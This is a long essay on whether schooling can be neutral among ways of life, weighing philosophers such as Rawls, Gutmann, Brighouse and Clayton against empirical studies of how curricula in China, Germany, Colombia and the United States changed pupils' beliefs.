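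This reply works only if an option is something a person could do, whether or not she can imagine doing it. But then a school could steer every pupil toward the same life without reducing anyone's options, as long as they all kept the skills for other lives. The demand for an open future would no longer protect children from the pressure that worried Ackerman. If an option must instead seem like a real possibility to the child, as Ebels-Duggan reads Feinberg, then every firm conviction she acquires is likely to close off some options, and no upbringing can avoid that.

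Gutmann's argument leaves open how much a child's options need to be narrowed. Ackerman already allowed parents to raise a small child in one culture, and a child can have a settled identity without accepting her parents' whole creed. In a passage Hauptli quotes from the book, Gutmann says a well-cultivated character constrains choice among lives at least as much as it expands it. But Gutmann later added that education constrains children's future choices without uniquely determining them, and that some constraints, such as political and religious indoctrination, are surely illegitimate. A liberal who wants children to grow up with some convictions and also learn about other lives can accept all of this.

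### Enough options, and the ability to change course

The simplest repair is to require enough options instead of as many as possible. The philosopher David Archard, whom Millum cites, has proposed a "satisficing" version of the open future, using the economists' term for accepting what is good enough. A threshold requires much less agreement than a ranking. Parents at the invented school would not have to decide whether five mathematical careers outweigh four religious ones. They might agree that every pupil should leave school able to read, to calculate, to understand her legal rights and to earn a living in at least one way outside her own community. Families or voters could then decide how to use the remaining hours. Each item on the list still expresses a view about what matters, and a community that hopes nobody will leave may well object to the last one. But supporters of the list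 can defend each item openly instead of presenting it as the result of a count.

A defender can also keep the idea that children should be able to revise their aims. Dietrich argues for this without assuming that an autonomous life is better than an obedient one. No parents can guarantee that their children will keep the faith they grew up in. A man may lose confidence in his religion because the father who taught it to him was violent, or because his church predicted that the world would end on a date that has passed. If he cannot examine his old beliefs or imagine living differently, he may be stuck in a life he no longer believes in. Secular people can lose their convictions too, so secular and devout parents both have reason to prepare their children for a loss of belief.

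Dietrich asks parents to prepare only for problems that are both serious enough and likely enough to deserve it. They don't need to buy expensive dental insurance, since doing without the best cosmetic treatment is no great harm, or teach wilderness survival, since civilization is unlikely to collapse soon. He thinks a crisis of faith meets both conditions, although he acknowledges there are no data on how often it happens.

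His practical demands are modest. Parents must let their children learn about their legal rights and the options outside the community, and must not frighten them so badly that they cannot act on their own judgment. Children must also have a chance to discover some of their talents. A devout family may keep its children out of school sports, but it must let them find out whether they are good with technology. Athletes and musicians usually have to start very young, so those talents will seldom support someone who leaves the community as an adult, whereas technical ability still might. By the same reasoning, the invented school should at least let every pupil try some mathematics, regardless of how many careers mathematics leads to.

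Some religious parents will complain that learning about other ways of life makes a crisis more likely, and Dietrich concedes that it may. He answers that people who can think their way through a crisis tend to suffer less, but this will not persuade parents who expect those who leave the faith to suffer forever. He also argues that parents who withhold the ability to do this fail to respect their children as free citizens. That argument relies on Rawls's account of reasonable citizens, who regard one another as free and equal, so Dietrich is neutral only among conceptions of the good that accept that citizens are free and equal.

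He also has to explain how children could learn to revise their aims without questioning their religion, since he does not want the state to make them question it. He suggests that they practice on smaller matters, such as whom to befriend and how to spend their free time. He thinks this will most likely be enough, but offers no evidence that someone who has learned to choose her own friends will be able to rethink her faith twenty years later.

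## How schools shape character and belief, and what studies have measured

Dietrich suggests that practice in small choices prepares people for large ones, which is a guess about how character forms. Schools rely on the same mechanism all day, as pupils repeat small acts such as waiting for a turn or checking an answer. These habits may last longer than pupils' memory of the lesson. If they do, a school can favor some ways of living over others without any teacher recommending one. Gutmann's claim that teaching cannot be neutral would then apply even to a school where no one discusses how to live.

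### The hidden curriculum

The American educationist Philip Jackson introduced the phrase "hidden curriculum" in *Life in Classrooms* (1968), after long periods of watching elementary school classes. Much of what he saw had little to do with the subject being taught. Pupils stood in line, raised hands that the teacher didn't notice, and put away half-finished work when the bell rang. Jackson grouped the demands on pupils under crowds, praise and power. A child in a crowd learns to postpone or give up what she wants. Because teachers and classmates judge her in public, she learns to work for approval and perhaps to hide her failures. She also learns to obey an adult who is not her parent. Jackson noted that teachers gave pupils a good deal of credit for trying hard and keeping the rules, regardless of how much they had understood.

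In the same year, the sociologist Robert Dreeben compared schools with families in *On What Is Learned in School*. A mother helps her son with his shoes and loves him because he is hers. His teacher has him for a year, in a class of children his age, and gives them all the same test to do alone. Dreeben argued that this arrangement teaches four norms. Independence means doing one's own work and taking responsibility for it. Achievement means expecting to be judged by results. Universalism means accepting that a rule applies to everyone in the same position, so a boy whose dog has died may still have to hand in his essay on time. Specificity means accepting that people in charge will deal with only one part of one's life, as a mathematics teacher deals with a pupil's mathematics. Dreeben thought that adults needed these norms as employees and citizens, and that families were badly placed to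 teach them.

These norms are useful in most ways of life, but more useful in some than in others. A community that shares its work and values loyalty above results has reason to dislike a school that makes every child work alone for a grade. Jackson and Dreeben inferred what pupils learn from how schools are organized. They did not measure how much pupils absorbed, and a child who has to wait in line every day may not become patient.

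Gutmann uses the hidden curriculum to argue against people who want schools to teach only facts and skills. The political theorist Murphy, in *Against Civic Schooling* (2004), quotes her observation that schools develop moral character while they teach basic skills, for example by making pupils sit next to children of other races and religions. Gutmann concentrates on schools because they are society's most deliberate form of instruction. Murphy agrees that schools teach values informally, but asks why, if much of their moral teaching is tacit, Gutmann neglects churches, workplaces and clubs, which also teach tacitly. She could answer that a seating plan is at least a public policy, which citizens can notice and argue about.

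### Timetables, exams, silences and company

Schools also influence pupils through decisions that look purely administrative, such as how many hours to give each subject. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) cites an estimate that German high school graduates once had about 1,000 hours of religious education and 240 of physics. Pupils could conclude from this which subject mattered more without being told.

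Pupils learn from examinations what counts as knowing a subject. Japan added informatics to its common university entrance test in 2025. According to *Impact of introducing "Informatics I" to the common university entrance examination* (2026), fewer than 20 percent of students in 2024 thought they had acquired programming skills, and about 55 percent did a year later. The researchers consider this rise too large to reflect better programming, and think students had mostly changed their standard for having acquired those skills. The study concerns a technical skill, but an exam in history or religion could presumably shift pupils' standards in the same way.

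Pupils may also learn from what a course omits. Arold and colleagues found that Bavaria's 1967 syllabus for Catholic religious education never mentioned non-Christian religions, while the 1979 syllabus had a section on them in grade 9. A pupil under the older syllabus heard nothing against Islam, but she had no occasion to think of it as something a person might believe. Authors and publishers make similar choices about whom to depict. *Separation of Church and State Curricula?*, a computational comparison of American textbooks, found few meaningful differences between public school books from Texas and California, but books for religious schools showed fewer women, and the people they showed had lighter skin.

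The language of instruction can affect which group pupils feel they belong to. The economists Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people in Catalonia who had more schooling in Catalan felt more Catalan, although the content of lessons had changed along with the language. Language policies can also backfire. Many American states restricted the teaching of German from 1917 onward, and the economist Vasiliki Fouka found that German Americans who had attended school under such bans were later more likely to marry within their own group and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

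Lindskog and Carelli (2024) argue that teachers who share a regime's ideology can amplify the effect of its curriculum. In Germany, the state pays teachers of religion, but the Catholic or Protestant church has to certify them, so pupils usually learn the creed from an adult who holds it. Classmates may have the opposite influence. Arold and colleagues suggest that once some pupils could openly choose a different class, even those who stayed in religious education may have learned that society accepted nonreligious people.

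### Values clarification: a method that tried to be neutral

The most serious attempt to keep moral teaching neutral was values clarification, which the American educationists Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon set out in *Values and Teaching* (1966). They wanted teachers to help children work out what they already valued instead of telling them what to value. Something counted as a person's value only if it passed seven tests. She had to have chosen it freely, from among alternatives, and after considering the consequences of each. She also had to cherish it, be willing to affirm it publicly, act on it, and do so repeatedly. The tests did not restrict what the value could be.

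In one popular exercise, pupils list twenty things they love to do, then mark which cost money, which they do alone, and when they last did each. A boy who lists fishing with his father may notice that he hasn't gone for a year. When a pupil volunteers something, the teacher asks whether he has considered alternatives or done anything about it lately, without praising or correcting what he said. Any pupil may decline to answer.

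Raths, Harmin and Simon also printed a classroom discussion about cheating. After the class has discussed honesty, a girl asks whether pupils may decide for themselves whether to be honest on tests. The teacher says they may decide what to value, but must be honest on tests in this class. The girl asks whether that isn't telling them what to value. The teacher says it isn't, because pupils may still choose dishonesty as a value but may not practice it here.

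She has found the method's weak point. A teacher has good reasons to forbid cheating, such as its unfairness to those who studied. But presenting them as reasons that apply to everyone would mean recommending honesty, which the method doesn't allow. So the teacher can present the rule only as a personal preference backed by penalties, and pupils may learn that moral rules are never anything more.

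The seven tests also favor some ways of life over others. Suppose a girl keeps the Sabbath because God commands it and her parents taught her to, and she has never considered doing otherwise. She has not chosen freely from among alternatives, so by the method's definition the Sabbath is not one of her values, however much she loves it, while a classmate who chose a religion after weighing several would pass easily.

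Evaluators could not show that the method did much good. In a 1978 review of the research, Alan Lockwood found no convincing evidence that it changed pupils' values or self-esteem, and he thought many of the studies were poorly designed. Later reviews by James Leming were similarly discouraging. These results also give reason to doubt the critics' charge that the method turned a generation into relativists, since lessons that had so little of their intended effect may not have had much other effect either. Harmin nevertheless had second thoughts, and wrote in 1988 that the emphasis on neutrality had probably undermined traditional morality and that teachers could reasonably say truthfulness was better than deception.

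In the second chapter of *Democratic Education*, Gutmann argues that values clarification teaches the wrong values. She does not object to its teaching values, since she thinks all moral teaching does. If a teacher treats every moral opinion as equally worthy, children learn that nobody can say who is right. Some children arrive at school believing that people of another race or religion should have fewer rights than they do. Gutmann thinks a teacher should criticize this belief, and that one who only helps the children clarify it has failed the classmates they despise. A defender could reply that the teacher may ask what would follow from the belief, which might make a child uneasy. But if the child thinks it over and is content with the answer, a teacher following the method has nothing more to say.

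### New politics textbooks in China

The effects of a curriculum are hard to isolate because countries usually change their schools when much else is changing too. Researchers therefore look for reforms that reached some pupils a little earlier than others.

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high school curriculum in different years. Pupils in the same province who started high school a year apart could study entirely different politics textbooks. The government was open about its purpose. In a 2001 document, the Ministry of Education called for schooling to give students "a correct worldview", and one of the textbook writers said the new politics books would influence a whole generation.

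For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Suppose younger students from a province that changed its textbooks in 2008 trust officials more than older ones do. The new books might be responsible, or younger students everywhere might be more trusting. The economists therefore compared this gap with the gap between the same age groups in provinces where both had used the same books, and took any remaining difference as their estimate of the new books' effect. This method, called difference in differences, works only if nothing else affected one age group in one province at the same time.

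Students taught from the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. These shifts all matched the government's aims. Most were between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of that size would move a student in the middle of a group of a hundred past about four to eight others.

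The economists also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people without a given view who adopt it because of the new books. If 60 students in a hundred lack a view and five of them adopt it because of the books, the persuasion rate is about 8 percent. The median rate across all the questions was also about 8 percent, and the rate was above 20 percent for more than a quarter of them. Earlier researchers had estimated persuasion rates of 3 to 8 percent for the American channel Fox News.

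The books did not achieve all of the government's aims. They made no statistically clear difference to students' sense of national or ethnic identity. Students became, if anything, less inclined to protect the environment, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. They were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity, for which young people in Beijing had few opportunities, did not clearly change.

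The students Cantoni and colleagues surveyed are unlikely to have simply repeated answers they had learned, though caution about criticizing officials may still have affected the figures. The survey avoided taboo subjects and questions that resembled exam questions, and the answers varied widely. When students rated their trust in local government from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 under both the old and new textbooks, but the share answering 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher under the new ones. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise.

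The sample is a greater worry, because only 18.6 percent of the students invited took the online survey. A paper follow-up reached 347 students who had not answered the online survey, and the effects were in the same direction in eight of twelve categories. Peking University students are also unusual. They had learned their textbooks thoroughly, which would make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for liberal and critical views, which might make them harder to persuade.

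VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, which reports an early version of the results, allows a rough comparison between the influence of school and home. The estimated effect of the new books on students' belief that China is democratic was 25 percent of a standard deviation, compared with 10 percent for having parents in the Communist Party. This suggests that families leave schools some room to influence students' beliefs. It does not show that textbooks matter more than families, because Party membership is a poor guide to what parents say at home.

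Part of the effect may have come from facts in the new textbook. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one were more likely to know that China elects village heads. Learning this could reasonably make a person think the country more democratic. Cantoni and colleagues could not separate the effect of information from the effect of slant, but they could largely rule out new teaching methods. The reform was supposed to reduce memorization, but students noticed no difference in how teachers taught, because everyone was still preparing for the same kind of college entrance exam.

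### Religion in Germany and Colombia

West Germany's 1949 constitution made religion a regular school subject. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states stopped requiring it and let families choose between religion and a new subject, usually called ethics. The churches themselves had asked for a compulsory alternative, because more and more pupils were dropping religion classes to get free time.

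Arold and colleagues combined three surveys covering up to 58,000 adults who started primary school between 1950 and 2004. They also used difference in differences, comparing states that changed their rules with states that had not changed theirs at the time. Adults who started school after a reform were less religious by 7 percent of a standard deviation. About 52 percent of respondents called themselves religious, and the reforms lowered that share by about three percentage points. The reforms also slightly reduced prayer and church attendance, and they lowered church membership, which in Germany means paying church tax.

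The reform had no detectable effect on trust, volunteering, life satisfaction, voting or political leaning. It seems that either ethics lessons affected these outcomes in the same way religious lessons had, or neither kind of lesson affected them. But people affected by the reform were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a job, and they had slightly fewer children. A parent who thinks a good life centers on family and worship could find these results troubling, even with no detectable change in trust or volunteering.

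These estimates are averages across everyone who was offered the choice, including the majority who stayed in religion classes. Even in recent years, only about a fifth of West German pupils have taken ethics or a similar subject, so the effect on a pupil who switched may be well above the average. But the reform also put pressure on the churches to modernize their own lessons, which probably caused some of the change.

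The study covered many adults, but they came from only eleven states, which makes chance harder to rule out. When the economists randomly shuffled the reform dates among the states a thousand times, nearly a tenth of the shuffles appear to have produced a fall in religiosity as large as the real one. But the result held up in many other checks, and it was larger when they compared only neighboring counties across state borders.

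In Germany, pupils became able to opt out of a long course of religious instruction. In Colombia, a much shorter course with no religious purpose also seems to have changed people's religion. Catholicism was Colombia's state religion until 1991, when a new constitution guaranteed freedom of belief and declared all churches equal before the law. From 1994, pupils needed fifty hours of lessons on the constitution to graduate from high school.

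Galindo-Silva and Herrera-Idárraga (2026), in *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change*, used national surveys from 2015 to 2021, when the former pupils were well into adulthood. Everyone in Colombia had lived through the change of constitution, but only people young enough to finish school from 1994 onward had taken the course. The economists checked whether the religious gap between high school graduates and non-graduates was different in the younger generation. They estimate that the course made people 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic. About 81 percent of all respondents still called themselves Catholic.

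Religious change in Colombia varied by region. On the Pacific and Atlantic coasts, where the Catholic Church had always been weaker, people moved to other Christian churches and attended services more often. In the Andean heartland, they were more likely to give up religion. Political ideology hardly changed. Galindo-Silva and Herrera-Idárraga conclude that the lessons made other affiliations seem legitimate, and that people chose from what was available nearby.

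Their comparison assumes that, without the course, the gap between graduates and non-graduates would have stayed the same from one generation to the next. The gap could have changed anyway if the kind of person who finished high school was changing, or if graduates absorbed the new constitution from newspapers and television faster than others did. The economists found no sign that the gap was changing among people who had left school before 1994, which supports the assumption but cannot rule out a change that began that year.

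Lessons can also change one belief without changing related ones. EconPol Forum's *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?* summarizes research on American states that changed how fully their science standards covered evolution. Pupils who were taught more about evolution were more likely to accept it as adults and to work in the life sciences. They were no less religious and their politics did not change, contrary to what many parents on both sides of the dispute over evolution have expected.

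### Why ordinary civics courses seem to do so little

An American civics course might give a pupil roughly fifty hours on the constitution, but political scientists have mostly found that such courses don't change pupils' values. Murphy surveys this research up to about 2003. The best-known study, a 1968 article by Kenneth Langton and M. Kent Jennings, used interviews with 1,669 high school seniors from across the United States. It found that taking civics made very little difference to how much the seniors knew about politics, and even less to their tolerance, trust or interest. Thirty years later, Richard Niemi and Jane Junn found that civics courses did add to pupils' knowledge if the courses were recent, covered many topics and included current events, but had almost no effect on attitudes. Jay Greene then reanalyzed the same data and concluded that a recent course helped only if the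 pupil was still taking it at the time of the test.

Schooling as a whole seems to have a larger effect, because people with more years of it tend to be more tolerant and more active in politics. The reason is hard to identify, since they also tend to have richer and better-educated parents. Norman Nie and two colleagues traced the link with tolerance to verbal skill, and found no effect from anything schools taught about tolerance. Another study that Murphy cites found that pupils who joined school clubs and activities were more active in politics as young adults. Jackson and Dreeben might have expected this, since clubs give pupils practice in running something together, but pupils who join clubs may already be more inclined to take part in group activities.

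Gutmann accepted in 1993 that studies "amply demonstrate" the small effect of ordinary civics courses on pupils' political knowledge, interest, trust and tolerance. But she blames the courses, and in her book, which Murphy quotes, she points out that researchers measure civics lessons "as they are, not as they might be". She would judge a course by how well pupils learn to argue about politics, which the usual questionnaires do not test. She also concedes that home will probably always shape people's politics more than school does.

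Murphy calls this "the perfect triumph of hope over experience". His footnotes include an exception, a curriculum designed specifically to teach tolerance. Its developers tested it experimentally and reported that pupils became more tolerant on average. One program evaluated by its own designers is weak support for Gutmann, but it suggests that some alternatives might work even though conventional courses have failed.

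### Murphy's alternative: teach knowledge and leave civic virtue alone

Murphy wants schools to teach pupils how government works and encourage them to take part in student government and community life, but not to try to make them patriotic or tolerant. He thinks teachers already have a moral task, which is to teach pupils to care about the truth. Elementary pupils would learn to be careful, thorough and persevering. Older ones would learn the humility, courage and impartiality they need to resist attractive falsehoods. Murphy calls these intellectual virtues and denies that an academic education consists of morally neutral skills. He therefore does not defend the state of individuals, although he shares its defenders' suspicion of schools that try to shape children's convictions.

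Murphy's first reason is the research on civics courses, and his second is that people who use schools to teach civic virtue end up falsifying what they teach. Education Next's *Tug of War*, a shorter statement of his case, recounts how Thomas Jefferson promised that his University of Virginia would follow truth wherever it led, but also spent two decades promoting a plagiarized and censored version of David Hume's *History of England* because he feared the original would make students conservative. Murphy sees the same temptation to falsify in Galston's call for a "pantheon of heroes". He argues that if civic educators keep civics separate from the academic subjects, pupils will ignore it as irrelevant, and if they work it into history and literature, they will start choosing facts and books for their moral effect.

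These two reasons are compatible, since a doctored history book can leave pupils ignorant without making them patriotic. But the first, Murphy's claim that schools are inept at giving pupils the right motives, also counts against his own proposal. A love of truth is a motive too, and he cites no study showing that schools teach it any better than they teach love of country.

The Colombian result creates a different problem for him, because teaching pupils what their constitution says about religion is exactly the kind of civic education he wants schools to provide. The official materials went beyond the constitution's text and emphasized tolerance and pluralism. But even a pupil who learned only that the law treats all churches as equals would have learned something that weakens the standing of the church the law used to favor. A school can teach only accurate facts and still change what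 its pupils believe about God, because the facts matter to them.

### When schooling changes minds

The older American studies and the newer reform studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because of sample size. With 1,669 seniors, the margin of error on a comparison between those who had taken civics and those who had not would be about a tenth of a standard deviation, so Langton and Jennings could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Germany. They were right that civics did not transform anyone, but they could not have detected a change of a few percentage points.

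The novelty of what schools teach probably matters too. An American senior in the 1960s had heard about democracy and the Constitution at home, on television and in earlier grades, so one more course repeated familiar material. Langton and Jennings noticed that the course did improve political knowledge among Black pupils, and thought it might be less redundant for them. In Colombia, schools began telling pupils that all religions were legally equal after the state had said the opposite for a century. The German results also fit this loosely. The effects appeared mostly in Catholic counties, where religious tradition tended to be more deeply rooted and an officially approved alternative may have been more surprising.

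The clearest effects are on beliefs close to what was taught. New Chinese textbooks about the government changed trust in officials but not trust in strangers, and American lessons on evolution changed beliefs about evolution but not about God. Exam stakes seem to matter less. The politics exam was much less important for Chinese pupils in the science track than for those in the humanities track, yet the new textbooks shifted both groups' views of government by about as much.

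Some effects fade within months, as Greene suspected civics knowledge does, and others last. The Colombians answered the survey more than twenty years after the course became compulsory, and some of the Germans were middle-aged. Effects may last longer when a lesson leads to a decision that is hard to reverse, such as leaving a church or choosing a career, but none of these studies tested this.

Most important for Gutmann's argument, none of the studies compares a school that influences pupils with one that doesn't. The German reform replaced compulsory religion classes with a choice between religion and ethics, and the Chinese reform replaced one politics textbook with another. A ministry that disliked both textbooks could write a third. If it abolished the subject instead, pupils would spend the hours on something else and draw their own conclusions from the subject's absence. Some influence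 on belief is therefore unavoidable, whether or not it is enough to make a policy non-neutral.

The same figures suggest that schools cannot reliably produce the adults they want. China's government chose the books and set the exams, yet on a typical question it persuaded about one in twelve of the students who did not already share its view. West German schools taught many pupils religion throughout their school years, yet nearly half of the adults surveyed did not consider themselves religious.

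## Which kinds of neutrality are impossible, and which survive

Defenders of neutral schooling can accept all of these findings. They reply that if a German reform made adults a little less religious, that only shows that schools cannot affect every way of life equally, which they never asked schools to do. A referee who applies the rules correctly may make a call that loses one team the match, but that alone does not make him biased. On this view, critics should judge a school by its reasons for teaching something, not by who gains from it. Defenders who reply this way give up neutrality of effect to keep other kinds of neutrality, so the worth of their reply depends on how useful those other kinds are in a school.

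### Effect, aim and justification

Rawls gave up neutrality of effect, which would require that a policy not make any conception of the good easier or harder to adopt and keep, relative to the others. He called it "an impracticable aim" (quoted in Κύρκου, 2017, *Liberal Education*). He argued that any reasonable political order has to restrict some ways of life, and that its institutions will encourage some and discourage others. For example, a state that protects freedom of conscience makes life harder for a religion that keeps its members by punishing those who leave.

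Rawls kept neutrality of aim, under which the state may not do anything intended to favor one conception of the good over another. Many neutralists also want neutrality of justification, under which the state must be able to defend its policies without assuming that one conception of the good is better than another. In Κύρκου's example, a state may ban smoking in public places to protect people's health, but not on the ground that smoking is intrinsically bad.

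In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten describes lawmaking with a formula that helps to distinguish the senses of neutrality. With intentions I, the state adopts policy P, which people can expect to have effects E. Neutrality of effect is a condition on E, while neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification are both conditions on I, since intentions include what someone wants to bring about and their reasons for wanting it.

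The philosopher Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, understood it as helping or hindering the parties to a conflict equally. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that strict political neutrality is impossible. One difficulty is choosing a baseline. If a country has long sold food to one of two nations at war, it helps that nation by continuing and hurts it by stopping, and people will disagree about which is neutral. But Raz also pointed out that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a state that cannot be perfectly neutral may still be more or less neutral.

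This makes Rawls's concession less final than it sounds. Suppose a ministry holds its graduation exam on a Saturday, when observant Jews may not write. Moving the exam to Tuesday removes an unequal burden and causes almost no trouble. It brings the policy closer to neutrality of effect, though not all the way. Most disputes are harder to settle, partly because people measure effects differently. They may look at how many followers each view gains or loses, how heavily a policy burdens those followers, or how easy each way of life is to pursue under the policy. The new exam date clearly lightens a burden, but it may not change how many people keep the Sabbath.

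### One course, three tests

Suppose a state requires every fourteen-year-old to take a weekly course in comparative religion. The course gives six religions and atheism equal time, and examiners ask only what people believe and on what grounds, as Mill wanted.

It will almost certainly fail the test of effect. A girl whose parents think every faith contains some wisdom will hear much the same at school, while a boy from a strict sect may hear a fair account of a rival religion for the first time. The Colombian lessons suggest that a few pupils like him will eventually leave their sect. The state could try to compensate the sect with extra lessons, but it would have to know how many members each lesson causes the sect to lose, and the extra lessons would have effects of their own.

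Whether the course passes the other two tests, of aim and justification, depends on the people who adopt it. Suppose three members of the education board vote for it. Anna wants pupils to get along with the neighbors they will work beside. She doesn't intend to favor any religion, and her reason doesn't assume that any is better, so she passes both tests. Boris wants the strict sects to shrink because he blames them for street violence. He fails the test of aim but passes the test of justification, because a person can want peace without thinking that sectarian lives are worse than others. Clara wants every faith to get an honest hearing because she believes that Christ told his followers to deal fairly with strangers. She passes the test of aim, since she isn't trying to help any religion, but fails the test of justification because her reason assumes that her own religion is true.

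Franklin-Hall's *What Parents May Teach their Children* (2019) illustrates the same gap with established churches. A Christian may oppose them because Christ said to render unto Caesar the things that are Caesar's, while a follower of Thomas Hobbes may support one only to keep the peace.

Anna, Boris and Clara have voted for the same course, and its effects don't depend on their reasons. A parent who reads the syllabus cannot tell whose reasons prevailed, and a large board may not have a single reason. The philosopher George Sher, whom Κύρκου cites, suggests asking instead whether at least one neutral argument supports the policy. This test doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, but it is easy to pass, because officials can usually find some neutral argument for what they already want to do.

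Patten thinks any test of intentions counts too many policies as neutral. A government might establish the majority's church only to strengthen the state's authority, without any view on whether the church's teaching is true. Its intentions would be neutral, but most people would call the policy biased. Similarly, the board could give half the religion course to Christianity because pupils will meet more Christians than anyone else. A Hindu family would have good reason to complain, even if nobody on the board preferred Christianity.

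He therefore proposes a further sense, neutrality of treatment, which applies to the policy itself and requires the state to give rival conceptions of the good equivalent help or hindrance. The course that gives half its time to Christianity fails this test, while the course with equal time passes, even if some pupils later leave their parents' religion. Parents can also check a syllabus much more easily than intentions. But someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent. A Lutheran and a Catholic may each want their own unit, while the board may think one unit on Christianity is enough for both.

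### Could a teacher offer autonomy without recommending it?

A board's neutral reasons for offering a course don't determine how a teacher teaches it. Brighouse distinguishes between facilitating autonomy, which means teaching children the skills to live by their own judgment, and promoting it, which means persuading them to use those skills. He wants schools only to facilitate it. He compares this to Latin teachers, who want their pupils to be able to use Latin but do not try to ensure that they use it in their lives.

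Brighouse's case starts from what adults owe to children, not from what the state needs from its citizens. He holds that justice requires everyone to have a real opportunity to live well, and that to live well a person needs a way of life that is good and that she endorses from the inside. A girl who grows up in a bad way of life, or in a good one she cannot endorse, will need to find another. Brighouse thinks she is more likely to find a good one if she can compare ways of life rationally.

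In Brighouse's curriculum, pupils would take the usual academic subjects and learn to recognize bad arguments. They would study religious, nonreligious and antireligious views of ethics, and read people's accounts of converting or losing their faith. Believers would probably come to class to make their own case, because he thinks a child cannot accept or reject a religion autonomously until she has heard somebody advocate it with some enthusiasm. Teachers would tell pupils that people live in different ways, but not that this variety is good.

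The comparison with Latin makes the teacher's task look easier than it is, because a pupil can learn Latin grammar without considering how to live. Brighouse himself offers a less favorable comparison with sport, where a coach can hardly teach children to play without also giving them the idea that the sport is worth playing. He also admits that a child needs some self-confidence before she will judge what authorities tell her, and that a school which builds this confidence will appear to promote autonomy. He concludes that the two kinds of teaching may be hard to tell apart in practice, but that their justifications still differ.

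A careful teacher could keep them further apart than a careless one. She could ask the class to assess a stranger's argument for fasting, and mark only the reasoning, never the conclusion. She could avoid asking who fasts at home or looking pleased when a boy says he has stopped. But a pupil may answer that people should fast because God commands it. If she asks for a further reason, he may learn that his answer was not good enough. If she moves on, he has not practiced the skill. She might ask him how a Buddhist would reply, which lets him practice without having to doubt. But if she does this every week, he will probably notice that she never treats God's command as a sufficient reason. At best she can promote autonomy less than she otherwise would, so this is a matter of degree too.

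Brighouse also denies that policies about children have to be neutral. He sees two possible reasons for a state to be neutral toward adults. Neutrality may help the state win their free consent, and it may show equal respect for people who identify closely with their views of how to live. He argues that neither reason applies to children, because they have not yet made any such view their own.

He thinks his argument is neutral because its controversial premise, that reason is the most reliable way to discover what is good, is about knowledge and not morality. People can revise such beliefs without changing who they are, he says, so the state does not disrespect them by relying on one. That may be true of most philosophers, but it is not true of a Pentecostal mother who believes that the Holy Spirit guides people better than argument does. Her belief is also about knowledge, but it shapes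 how she prays, whom she trusts and perhaps whom she marries, so she could not give it up without becoming a very different person.

The political theorist Shelley Burtt objected that some deeply religious lives may be possible only for people who were not exposed to secular alternatives too early or too insistently. Brighouse replied that adults from secular homes do convert to such lives, which suggests that a broad education does not make them impossible. He thought liberals should care about how people decide to stay in a religion or leave it, rather than how many leave, because someone who leaves under the influence of advertising and peer pressure is no freer than someone who stays out of fear.

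### Rawls asks for less, and Gutmann doubts the difference

Rawls would require less of schools than Brighouse does. Schouten (2018), in *Political liberalism and autonomy education*, quotes Rawls's remark that political liberalism "requires far less" than the liberalisms of Kant and Mill. Rawls expected critics to say that teaching children to understand a liberal constitution also teaches them a liberal view of life, "in effect, though not in intention". He granted that this may happen to some of them, which is consistent with the rest of his view because he had never promised equal effects.

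In *Civic Education and Social Diversity*, Gutmann (1995) argued that political liberalism often leaves no more room for diversity than the liberalism of Kant or Mill. She thinks democratic citizens owe each other respect as well as toleration. Toleration requires them only to leave one another alone, but respect means taking seriously the ideas of people who live differently. Suppose a class debates whether shops should open on Sundays. To take the churchgoers seriously, a pupil has to understand why anyone would give a day each week to God, and then weigh that against a shop assistant's wages. Once she can do this, she can also question how she spends her own Sundays, which is why Gutmann thinks political and personal skills largely overlap.

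The political theorist Stephen Macedo reaches a similar conclusion in *Diversity Within the Bounds of Justice*, where he says the contrast between liberals who tolerate diversity and liberals who educate every child for autonomy is "overdrawn".

Gutmann's argument seriously weakens a common argument for political liberalism, that it is easier for religious minorities to live with. But the overlap she describes is in what pupils learn, so it doesn't count against neutrality of aim or justification. A doctor may prescribe a painkiller knowing that it will make the patient drowsy, without prescribing it for that purpose. A devout father may not care about this distinction if his daughter loses her faith either way, but it could still make a practical difference to him. If another lesson would teach citizenship equally well and disturb her less, a school that wants her to doubt has a reason to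 refuse it, while a school that merely foresees her doubts does not.

The argument from citizenship may also justify less than Gutmann needs. Brighouse objects that a good citizen of a liberal democracy is free to stay out of politics, except perhaps when justice is under threat. Schouten doubts that the needs of citizenship alone can justify educating every child for autonomy. A democracy could presumably survive if a few small communities went without such an education. She thinks political liberals should therefore add an argument from the child's own interests, and tries to construct one that people with different conceptions of the good could accept.

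### Should parents be neutral too?

Rawls applied neutrality to the state, and the philosopher Matthew Clayton extended it to parents in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). Franklin-Hall, who disagrees with Clayton, says the argument relies on three resemblances between parents and governments. Parents use coercion; a father, for example, may send his daughter to her room but not his neighbor. A child does not choose her family, just as most people do not choose their state. And a family, like a state, has deep and lasting effects on how a person's life goes.

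Clayton infers that parents should raise their children on grounds that reasonable people of any outlook could accept. Parents may tell their children what they believe, but they should not baptize them or try to make them believers. He considers this a moral duty but would not make it law, because enforcing it would require intolerable surveillance of families.

Clayton and Brighouse disagree about whether neutrality protects children. Brighouse thinks it does not, because children have no settled conception of the good for anyone to respect. Clayton appeals to the views the child may hold as an adult. At thirty, a woman may reasonably reject the religion by which her parents governed her, and he thinks she may then object to having been raised in it. Even if she was always free to leave, he thinks she should also have been free to decide whether to join.

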